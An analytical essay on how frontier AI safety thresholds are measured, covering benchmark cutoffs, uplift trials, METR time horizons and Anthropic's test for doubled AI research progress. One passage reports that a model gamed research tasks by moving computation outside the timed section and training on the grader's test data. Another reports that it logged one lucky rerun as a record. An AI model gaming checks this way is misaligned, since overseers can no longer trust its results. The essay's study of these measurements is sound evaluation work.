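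The numbers matter more directly after a disaster, because developers must report a catastrophe to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The law does not define "serious injury", so two officials might disagree about whether an incident harmed 45 people or 55. The phrase "materially contribute" has the same weakness as "directly caused" in Anthropic's first policy. If criminals used a model to write some of the software that shut down a group of hospitals, investigators might know the number of deaths within days but still argue years later about whether the attack would have worked without the model.

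## What do companies measure when they test a model against a score, an uplift factor or a task length?

California's SB 53 lets large developers choose the tests for their own thresholds. Many of the numbers they report are scores on a fixed set of questions, measures of how much a model improves people's work, or the length of the tasks it can finish. These numbers all depend on decisions that are rarely specified in the thresholds, such as which tools the model had or which people it was compared with.

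### Limits on a score

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, began with a blank. In a draft framework from February 2025, xAI (2025) listed a test of practical virology on which the average expert scored 22.1%, and gave its own threshold as "X% (e.g. 15%)". It intended to choose the real figures later. By August it had chosen some, though they concerned how a model behaves rather than how much virology it knows. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes two of them. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The model also had to be dishonest less than half of the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to state things they don't believe.

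xAI developed the restricted questions with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, for internal use. The answer rate depends on the mix of questions. A model that answers 8 out of 100 fails, but if the company adds another 100 that any model would refuse, the same model answers 8 out of 200 and passes.

A rate of one in 20 also doesn't determine how much a persistent attacker could learn. If every attempt at a question has a 5% chance of succeeding, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer. If the model instead always answers the same 5% of questions and refuses the rest, trying again is useless, but anyone can get those answers on the first try. Which case is worse depends on what the answered questions are about.

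xAI used the limit on dishonesty to manage the risk that a model escapes human control. A LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, raises a more basic objection, that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risks of that kind. The objection seems right. Lying because a user pressed for it is very different from hiding plans from a developer, and a model could do well on MASK and still hide its plans. The limit is also lax, since a model that lies 49% of the time passes. xAI did plan to add limits on other benchmarks.

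xAI (2026) has since sorted the behaviours it tests into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and dual-use abilities such as hacking. The limit on restricted questions belongs with the first of these and the limit on MASK with the second. Neither shows what a model is able to do.

The coding company Magic used a score to decide when it needed proper tests for dangerous abilities. In its policy, it promised to have those tests ready by the time a model passed 50% on a set of programming problems, or to halt development until they were. It did not presume that a model that passed was dangerous. A crude measure is sensible for this purpose, because a company loses little by starting its tests slightly too early.

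Somebody still has to decide how many attempts a model gets. Suppose a model always solves 30% of the problems, never solves 40%, and has a one-in-three chance of solving each of the remaining 30% on any attempt. With one attempt per problem, it scores 40%. With three attempts per problem and credit for any success, it scores 51% and sets off the trigger.

### The difference between 0.79 and 0.81

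Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave only to selected partners, reports a score much closer to the threshold. Anthropic had worked with SecureBio and two other firms on two long tasks that test whether a model can plan the whole process of acquiring a dangerous virus. Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had scored 0.79, and Mythos Preview scored 0.81. On the other, Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 and Mythos Preview scored 0.94.

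If the score were the share of attempts that succeeded, Anthropic would need about 3,000 attempts with each model to be reasonably sure that a gap of 0.02 was real, according to the usual formula for sampling error. Scores that give partial credit usually vary less. If a typical attempt landed 0.1 away from the model's average, about 190 attempts with each model would be enough. Anthropic made eight attempts per model on a different biology test in the same system card. With eight attempts here and the same 0.1 spread, the margin of error on the gap would be about 0.1 in either direction, which is five times the gap.

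Anthropic also tests several versions of a model, saved at different points in training, and reports the highest score among them. This is a cautious way to estimate the most the model can do, but it pushes scores up. Suppose five versions all have a true score of 0.78 and Anthropic makes eight attempts with each. If attempts vary as much as in the last example, the best of the five results will on average be about 0.82, high enough for the model to look notable.

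Very little depended on the 0.81 in practice. Anthropic described the score as narrowly beating the older model's, and said it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons. The company applied strong safeguards anyway, as it had with other models of this kind. Its other evidence was mixed. The median expert who tried the model rated its help at 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, the grade Anthropic had named as a meaningful signal. But Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. If the safeguards had depended on the 0.80 alone, Opus 4.6 would have needed them based on one virology task but not the other.

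The exact cutoff doesn't matter when the results are far from it. Anthropic used the experts' average of 22.1% as its own cutoff for the virology test in xAI's draft. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Mythos Preview 57.4%, so both would have passed a cutoff of 15%, 22% or 40%. It is harder to tell what such a score means, because a model can beat virologists on an exam without being able to guide anyone through the work.

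### What the testers give the model

The tools a model is given can change its result much more than chance does. In one test of AI research skills, Anthropic asks a model to make a piece of code run faster, and treats a 200-fold speed-up as equivalent to eight hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and lets it work in many steps. That was just below the threshold, and less than the 252-fold speed-up of the older Opus 4.5. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up, more than twice the threshold.

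A model's score also depends on the prompts it is given. Anthropic's testers study the cases in which a model fails and rewrite their prompts to address them, so the score partly reflects how much effort the testers made. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model could do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. A model that falls just short of a threshold may well exceed it once somebody writes a better scaffold.

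### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial is like a drug trial. Researchers recruit people with similar training and randomly assign them to work with or without the model. Everyone gets the same task and amount of time. Ideally, the graders don't know who had the model.

The researchers can report the model's effect as a difference or as a factor, and the two can give very different impressions. Suppose that 5 of 20 people succeed without the model and 12 of 20 succeed with it. The success rate rises by 35 percentage points, and the uplift factor is 2.4. If only 1 of 20 succeeds at a harder task without the model and 8 of 20 succeed with it, the rise is still 35 points, but the factor is 8. One more lucky success in the group without the model would cut that factor to 4. An uplift factor is therefore least stable when hardly anyone can do the task unaided, which is usually the case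 for dangerous tasks.

Researchers can also measure uplift in time. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning an AI model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so the speed-up was

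8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

Everyone in the trial had an AI model, so the factor of 1.8 measures the benefit of the newer model over the older one. The benefit over working without AI could be much larger. METR also counted only the hours people spent actively working. The factor might have been different if METR had included the time they spent waiting for the model or the script.

### From "significantly help" to 1.8 failures

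Anthropic states its threshold for known biological weapons in words. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. In one of the tests for this threshold, biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus whose methods are already published. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic decided that the result would be notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, which is 10% of the possible total.

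The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the ten who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos group. The groups were small, but the Mythos group clearly missed the threshold. Even its best protocol had two critical failures, which was more than the threshold allowed as an average.

Comparisons between the models are less certain. In an earlier trial, people with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, so people seem to have written worse protocols with its successor, Opus 4.6. With ten people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. It could also easily be due to different conditions, since the earlier participants could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later ones had three.

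The cutoff of 1.8 doesn't really measure uplift, because it doesn't depend on how the group without the model performed. If the virus had been easier, people with only the internet might have averaged 1.5 failures, and a useless model would have met the cutoff. The participants were also biologists with PhDs, while the threshold is about science graduates. The biologists probably write better protocols than the graduates would, so a result well short of the cutoff is reassuring about the graduates too. But the graduates wouldn't necessarily gain less from the model, since several of the experts who tried Mythos Preview reported that it helps most where the user knows least.

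Anthropic ran another trial for its higher threshold, which concerns new weapons far worse than those of the past. It would have counted the result as notable if even one of ten participants had produced a credible plan that was much improved by the model, but none did. A rule about the best participant suits the danger better than a rule about the average, since one successful group would be enough for a catastrophe. But it also makes a notable result more likely as more people take part. If each participant has a 5% chance of producing such a plan, the chance of seeing at least one is 40% with ten participants and 87% with 40.

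This higher threshold also uses the phrase "significantly help". Anthropic admitted that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models had already crossed it, because they make almost any expert more productive. Anthropic said it would probably revise the wording, and in the meantime interpreted the phrase as the kind of help that constant access to a world-leading expert would give.

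### A result without a cutoff

In November 2026 Anthropic published the results of an exercise where teams of experts worked on two scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. If the teams used all of their 16 hours, or two working days, they worked about 7.5 times faster with Mythos 5.2, compared with 4.2 times for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which details mattered.

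In his system card review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model had not crossed the higher biology threshold, but objected that Anthropic had not made clear how high the numbers would have to be to trigger it. He wrote of the whole procedure that "a bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe."

His objection is especially strong here because the estimated time saved almost doubled from one model to the other, while feasibility stayed low. A reader can't tell whether saving 30 working days would have been enough to trigger the threshold, or whether no amount of time saved would have counted until somebody scored 8 for feasibility. The 15 days are also the graders' guess about work the teams did not do. Most participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, but people may misjudge what they could have done without a tool they have just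 used.

A published cutoff restrains a company only if the company also says in advance what it will do when a model passes it. Anthropic published several cutoffs for Mythos Preview, and the model passed some of them without any immediate consequence, partly because the safeguards were already in place.

### Ability in hours

METR tries to put models of very different ability on one scale by measuring the length of task they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It is not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

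As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers first pay skilled programmers and other specialists to do the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed. They then have a model attempt each task several times, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The curve assumes that for a task which takes people a time t, the model's chance of success is

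1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%. For a model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, it is about 70% for a three-hour task and 80% for a task of 1.2 hours. The length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is therefore only a tenth of its 50% horizon, so a policy that mentions a task length must also say how often the model has to succeed.

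A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A dangerous task of that length might belong to any of these groups.

Anthropic's first policy had a threshold based on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In late 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. METR used this estimate as part of its case that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement. The estimate was precise enough for that purpose, but would not have been enough to show whether the model had reached two hours.

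The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a much wider 95% confidence interval, from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. In a January note for METR (2026), a researcher who helped develop the measure wrote that people overstate its precision and admitted having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

### What moves a time horizon

METR (2026) followed this in March with an analysis of how much its own modelling choices matter. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026), looked at the human times in more detail. The table lists the main findings of both, and one from the January note.

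| Choice | Effect on the 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of 2 either way | METR, March |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually 5–10% either way for others | METR, March |
| The shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | METR, March |
| Correcting for random error in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but possibly 0–60% | METR, March |
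| Counting people's failed attempts | 28–47% higher | ErnestScribbler |
| Timing people who are all unusually fast or slow | A factor of 2.3 either way | ErnestScribbler |
| Testing the visual use of a computer instead of programming | 40–100 times lower | METR, January |

Using only private tasks cuts Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of the drop comes from a few public code-optimisation problems on which the model did extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and the model is also good at similar problems elsewhere, so the high scores may be genuine. But anyone who thinks a fair test should use only private tasks would put the model below an eight-hour threshold instead of above it.

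Fitting a curve can also give a better model a shorter horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had made no mistakes on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, and without them it was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

The human times used to measure task length are imprecise. METR estimates that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Some tasks have no reliable time, so the researchers estimate one. The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience but have never seen the project before, and METR thinks that someone who did such work every day would be faster. A policy that refers to "an expert" could mean either a skilled newcomer to the project or someone who does that work daily.

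Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from three minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

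How fast time horizons grow is much better established than how long they are. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR's programmers all take twice as long as they should, every model's horizon is double what it should be, but the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. People can therefore still measure how fast AI is improving, but a threshold of eight hours depends on the length of the horizon itself.

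### When the tasks run out

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time, testers need both shorter and longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, where the leading models' horizons lay in 2025, and pointed out that the tasks' topics were public.

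METR later enlarged the set to about 230 tasks, but none took longer than 30 hours. A model with a horizon of 20 hours would succeed on most of them, so its estimate would depend on a few failures and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's formula could still produce such an estimate, but there were too few long tasks to support it. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

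In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results on a set that included much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially and puts the doubling time on the original plot at four months. At that pace, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the human times equals almost five months of progress, so a company that misjudged a threshold by this much would act almost five months too early or too late.

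The researchers also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America reports that the researchers asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A long time horizon therefore shows ability at programming and similar work with clear answers, but would be a poor guide to whether a model could choose a research direction or plan a complicated crime.

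The gap may be larger still in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons based on benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are unreliable, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general index of models' abilities instead of using METR's direct measurements, and the two companies may not define a task or a success as METR does. But even a tenfold gap would matter to a policy that sets a limit in hours. If horizons doubled every four months on both kinds of work, models would reach the limit on benchmark tasks about 13 months before they reached it in ordinary work.

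## Has the threshold of doubled AI progress been crossed?

A time horizon describes what a model can do at one moment, but Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on how fast such abilities improve. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is so close to the threshold of two that whether progress has crossed it depends on which past period counts as normal and how much of the speed-up has to come from AI.

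### Why Anthropic chose a speed

Suppose researchers need a year to build a better AI model, and the new model helps them so much that the next one takes nine months. That model helps even more, so its successor takes six. AI progress would be speeding itself up. Anthropic warns in its policy that the other dangers it tracks, such as help with making biological weapons, could then all develop very quickly. Safeguards that take a year to build might come too late.

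Anthropic chose doubling as an early warning of this feedback loop, not as the point of disaster. It worries less about other causes of faster progress. A company that hires twice as many researchers may speed up for a while, but those researchers don't make the next round of hiring any faster. Anthropic therefore has to estimate both the pace of progress and how much of any increase AI has caused.

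### A definition that became more exact

In February 2026 the policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one. By April, when Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model would cross the threshold if it could either replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up progress, for example by doubling its pace.

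The July version describes the doubling in more detail. Progress counts as doubled only if Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace must also be at least twice the fastest that the company sustained over three or more generations of models before AI contributed much.

Suppose Anthropic's fastest sustained pace was 10 points a year on some scale. If it now has enough extra chips to expect 12 points a year without AI, the threshold is 24. If good ideas have become harder to find and it would expect only 8, the threshold is 20, twice its past pace. Anthropic can look up its past pace, but it can only guess how fast it would progress today without AI.

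The July version also requires it to be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research. In April, Anthropic had looked for a stricter "AI-attributable 2× acceleration". If progress doubles and AI causes most but not all of the increase, that meets the July wording but not the April wording.

### Research tasks that became too easy

In earlier system cards, Anthropic reported results on automated research tasks, such as making the code that trains a language model run faster. It used the tasks as rule-out tests, because a model that failed them lacked abilities it would probably need to speed up research. A model that passed might still be unable to speed up research.

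Mythos Preview made the training code run 52 times faster on average, where a fourfold improvement counted as four to eight hours of expert work. It passed the eight-hour level on every task, and the 40-hour level on two of the three tasks that had one. It also found two new ways to cheat. In one task it moved the calculation outside the timed part of the program, and in another it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded those attempts from the scores.

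Anthropic could no longer use the tasks to rule anything out, and it had nothing equally objective to replace them with. It turned to trends in benchmark scores, which it called highly noisy, and to reports from its staff, which it called inherently subjective.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic asked 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffolding. Even if the 18 were a random sample of the technical staff, as many as 27% of the staff might have believed the model could already do this. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions.

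An earlier survey, on Claude Opus 4.6, had similar weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed the Risk Report that relied on it and criticised the survey's small sample, its coarse answer options and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report also relied heavily on non-public evidence.

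METR's most important objection was that AI could greatly speed up research before AI could fully automate it. Asking whether a model can replace a researcher is a reasonable way to check whether it could take over the staff's jobs, but the answer gives little evidence of whether progress has doubled.

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, compared with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four. A geometric mean gives less weight to extreme answers than an ordinary average does. If three people report factors of 1, 4 and 16, the ordinary average is 7 and the geometric mean is 4.

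Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what this figure means. On one reading, AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking, which the article considers very unlikely. But staff may have meant only the tasks for which they use AI. If AI makes half of a person's work four times faster and doesn't affect the rest, the overall speed-up is

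1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6

People may also misjudge their own speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers do 246 tasks in projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. In a LessWrong thread, wunan cites this trial as evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them, and as a reason to doubt an earlier Anthropic survey in which the median heavy user reported a twofold gain.

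METR (2026) reported in February that, when it tried to update the trial, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These refusals probably lowered the measured benefit, since the developers who most dislike working without AI are likely to be those who gain most from it. METR believed that the benefit had grown since early 2025, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with progress without AI, which becomes harder to observe as more people depend on AI.

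Counting code avoids relying on people's opinions, but it can overstate productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several economic models, and all of them implied that researchers' output had more than doubled if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

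### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even an accurate productivity figure would not be enough to determine the pace of AI progress, because labour is only one input. In April, Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity less than doubled the overall pace of progress. It thought that doubling the pace would take a gain of about 40-fold.

The 40-fold figure can be used to estimate how much a smaller gain in researchers' output would speed up progress. If progress grows as a fixed power of output, and multiplying output by 40 doubles progress, the power is about 0.19. A fourfold gain in output would then speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.3.

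Cotra uses a more generous conversion. She treats researchers' labour and computing power for experiments as equally important in improving the software, so the pace of software progress grows with the square root of labour. A fourfold gain in labour doubles that pace. If better software and bigger training runs normally contribute half of progress each, overall progress then rises by half, and a ninefold gain in labour would double it.

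In November Cotra cited informal reports from Anthropic staff that the company's internal models made them about 12 times as productive. The table shows what the April and November figures imply under each conversion.

| Staff's reported gain | Overall progress, using Anthropic's April estimate | Overall progress, using Cotra's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| 12× | 1.6× | 2.2× |

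If staff are right about the factor of 12, Anthropic is well below its threshold on one conversion and above it on the other. Both conversions are crude. For example, Cotra's leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and she thinks sustaining a doubled pace may now take a gain of about ten, instead of the four to nine needed at the start.

### Combining hundreds of benchmarks into one rate

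Anthropic also began to measure the pace of progress directly. It adapted an index from the research group Epoch AI that uses item response theory, which estimates difficulty and ability together. In a common version of the method, a model of ability C has an expected score on a benchmark of difficulty D of

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit better scores 73%, and a model two units better scores 88%. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It can put two models on the same scale even if they have never taken the same test, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them.

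Anthropic then plotted the scores of its best models against time and fitted two straight lines that meet at a chosen date, the breakpoint. The slope ratio is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one, and it is two if the rate of progress has doubled. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, each at the date of a recent model, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

An invented example shows why the choice of breakpoint can matter so much. Suppose that a company's models score 100, 105, 110 and 115 at six-month intervals. The next model scores 118 three months later, and the newest scores 126 three months after that. For simplicity, each slope runs from the first model in its period to the last. If the later period starts with the model that scored 110, progress speeds up from 10 points a year to 16, a ratio of 1.6. If it starts with the model that scored 115, the ratio is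 2.2, and if it starts with the one that scored 118, the ratio is 3.1. The ratio rises because the last big jump counts for more as the later period gets shorter.

The newest model's score is also the most uncertain, because few benchmarks are hard enough to test it properly. Anthropic estimated the error by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This estimate accounts for chance variation in which benchmarks were included, but not for whether the collection was a good one. Anthropic said the choice of benchmarks was its greatest uncertainty.

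The choice of models matters too. Anthropic used only models that beat all of its earlier ones. Epoch AI looks for acceleration in four versions of the data, including one with only record-setting models and one with only the large companies' main numbered releases, to check that the result doesn't depend on that choice.

The index's scale is also a problem. Anthropic's policy defines doubled progress in terms of computing power and efficiency, not points on an index. A slope ratio of two would mean the same thing only if each point represented the same proportional gain everywhere on the scale. If points near the top required half as much real improvement as points lower down, steady progress would look like a doubling.

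### Anthropic's reasons for deciding no

Even if two of the three slope ratios had been above two, Anthropic would still have needed to know the cause. It concluded in April that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

Anthropic argued that the gains it could identify came from human research. The people involved said in interviews that the AI models of the time, which were less capable, had not helped them significantly. This is the company's most relevant argument, since a feedback loop requires AI to have caused the gains. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, as Anthropic acknowledged, because the discoveries are secret. Researchers may remember their own ideas better than a model's suggestions, but they seem unlikely to overlook help large enough to double progress.

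Anthropic also pointed out that the slope measured the work that went into Mythos Preview, not the work that Mythos Preview would do on later models. This means the index couldn't yet be used to determine whether the model had crossed the threshold, so the point isn't evidence that the model was below it. The policy is supposed to give an early warning, but the index would give it late, because it reflects a model's effect on research only after the model's successors appear.

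Anthropic also made an argument about how productivity gains convert into progress. That argument holds if doubling progress takes anything close to a 40-fold gain in productivity, and a fourfold gain would not have been enough on Cotra's assumptions either. The two approaches lead to the same conclusion, at least for April.

Finally, Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a human's plan. The company admitted that checking only the positive claims biased the result. Such a check can only lower the total, because it can correct exaggerated contributions but not find ones that staff overlooked.

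Anthropic relied more on its daily use of the model than on any of these arguments. The model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. In one example the company gave, Mythos Preview was asked to speed up a program. After it had finished improving the code, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them with identical code, and recorded one lucky measurement as a new record. A good researcher wouldn't do that, but a model with bad judgement can still save people a lot of time. Anthropic argued that a model couldn't dramatically speed up research without replacing many senior staff, but it expected this and had not shown it.

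### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August Anthropic published a Risk Report covering its models as of 15 July. Benzinga (2026) reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products, and that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident about this than before.

METR also read the private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was "plausible" that the true factor exceeded two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

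Both descriptions of 1.97 are correct, but a reader who knows the threshold will draw opposite conclusions from them. "Not yet by a factor of 2" sounds like a result on the safe side. The estimate is only 0.03 below the threshold, far less than any plausible error, so nobody could have known which side the true value was on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

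### An outside investigation

METR published this review on 5 November, together with a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed some 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny, but it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

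The investigators saw much more than outsiders normally do, but Lorica notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Partway through the investigation, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster. The removed evidence includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks.

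Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public figures. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.) That may be right about METR's overall judgement, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it.

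The public figures come mainly from Anthropic's index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration was closer to 1.3 or to 3. Mowshowitz reports that an earlier system card put the figure at about 1.7, and that it rose to 1.9 when newer internal models were added. Outsiders who can test only released models would therefore probably get a lower estimate, and they couldn't check the higher one.

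METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone is therefore speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. One way to get this figure is to raise 2 to the power of 0.8, which gives about 1.74. If AI instead supplies 80% of the additional progress, the factor is 1.8. Both figures are below 2, so Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold under the April standard, which requires a doubling attributable to AI. The July wording requires only that AI plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, and 80% is surely substantial.

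The index is also a narrow measure of "aggregate capabilities". It consists of tests with clear answers, and METR was uncertain how closely they track broader real-world ability. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although some researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

### The odds of a doubling

The chance that the true figure exceeds two can be estimated with the same formula that inspectors use for readings near a limit, provided that METR's informal range is treated as a statistical interval. METR did not call it one. Suppose, then, that there is a 95% chance that the true acceleration lies between 1.3 and 3, with the best estimate at 1.9. Because the acceleration is a ratio, it makes sense to work with logarithms. The standard uncertainty is

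u = (ln 3 − ln 1.3) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.21

and the chance that the true figure is above two is

1 − Φ((ln 2 − ln 1.9) / 0.21) ≈ 40%

If the range is a 90% interval instead, the chance is 42%.

METR's narrower confidence interval for the index, from 1.5 to 2.8, doesn't give a clearer answer. The chance that the index exceeds two is 37% if the calculation uses METR's central estimate of 1.9, and 56% if it uses 2.05, the interval's midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

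Small changes to the baseline matter just as much. The policy calls for a comparison with progress before AI contributed much, but AI tools were already common in 2025. If those tools sped up progress in METR's baseline period by 10%, the acceleration is 1.9 × 1.1, or 2.09. The policy also calls for the baseline to be the fastest sustained pace, and METR acknowledged that its baseline period might have been unusually slow. If progress was 10% faster in an earlier period, the acceleration is 1.9/1.1, or 1.73. The table applies the same uncertainty to each case.

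| Assumption | Acceleration | Chance that it exceeds two |
|---|---|---|
| METR's central estimate | 1.9 | 40% |
| AI had already sped up the baseline period by 10% | 2.09 | 58% |
| An earlier sustained stretch was 10% faster than the baseline period | 1.73 | 25% |
| The calculation includes other companies' models | 1.4 | 5% |

METR had two possible explanations for the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The policy does not specify whose models belong in the calculation.

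People also tend to lose track of the baseline when they repeat the result. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and Cotra compares the latest year with the twelve months before it. METR's baseline covered 19 months, and the policy's covers at least three generations of models. The pace of progress may have differed between these periods.

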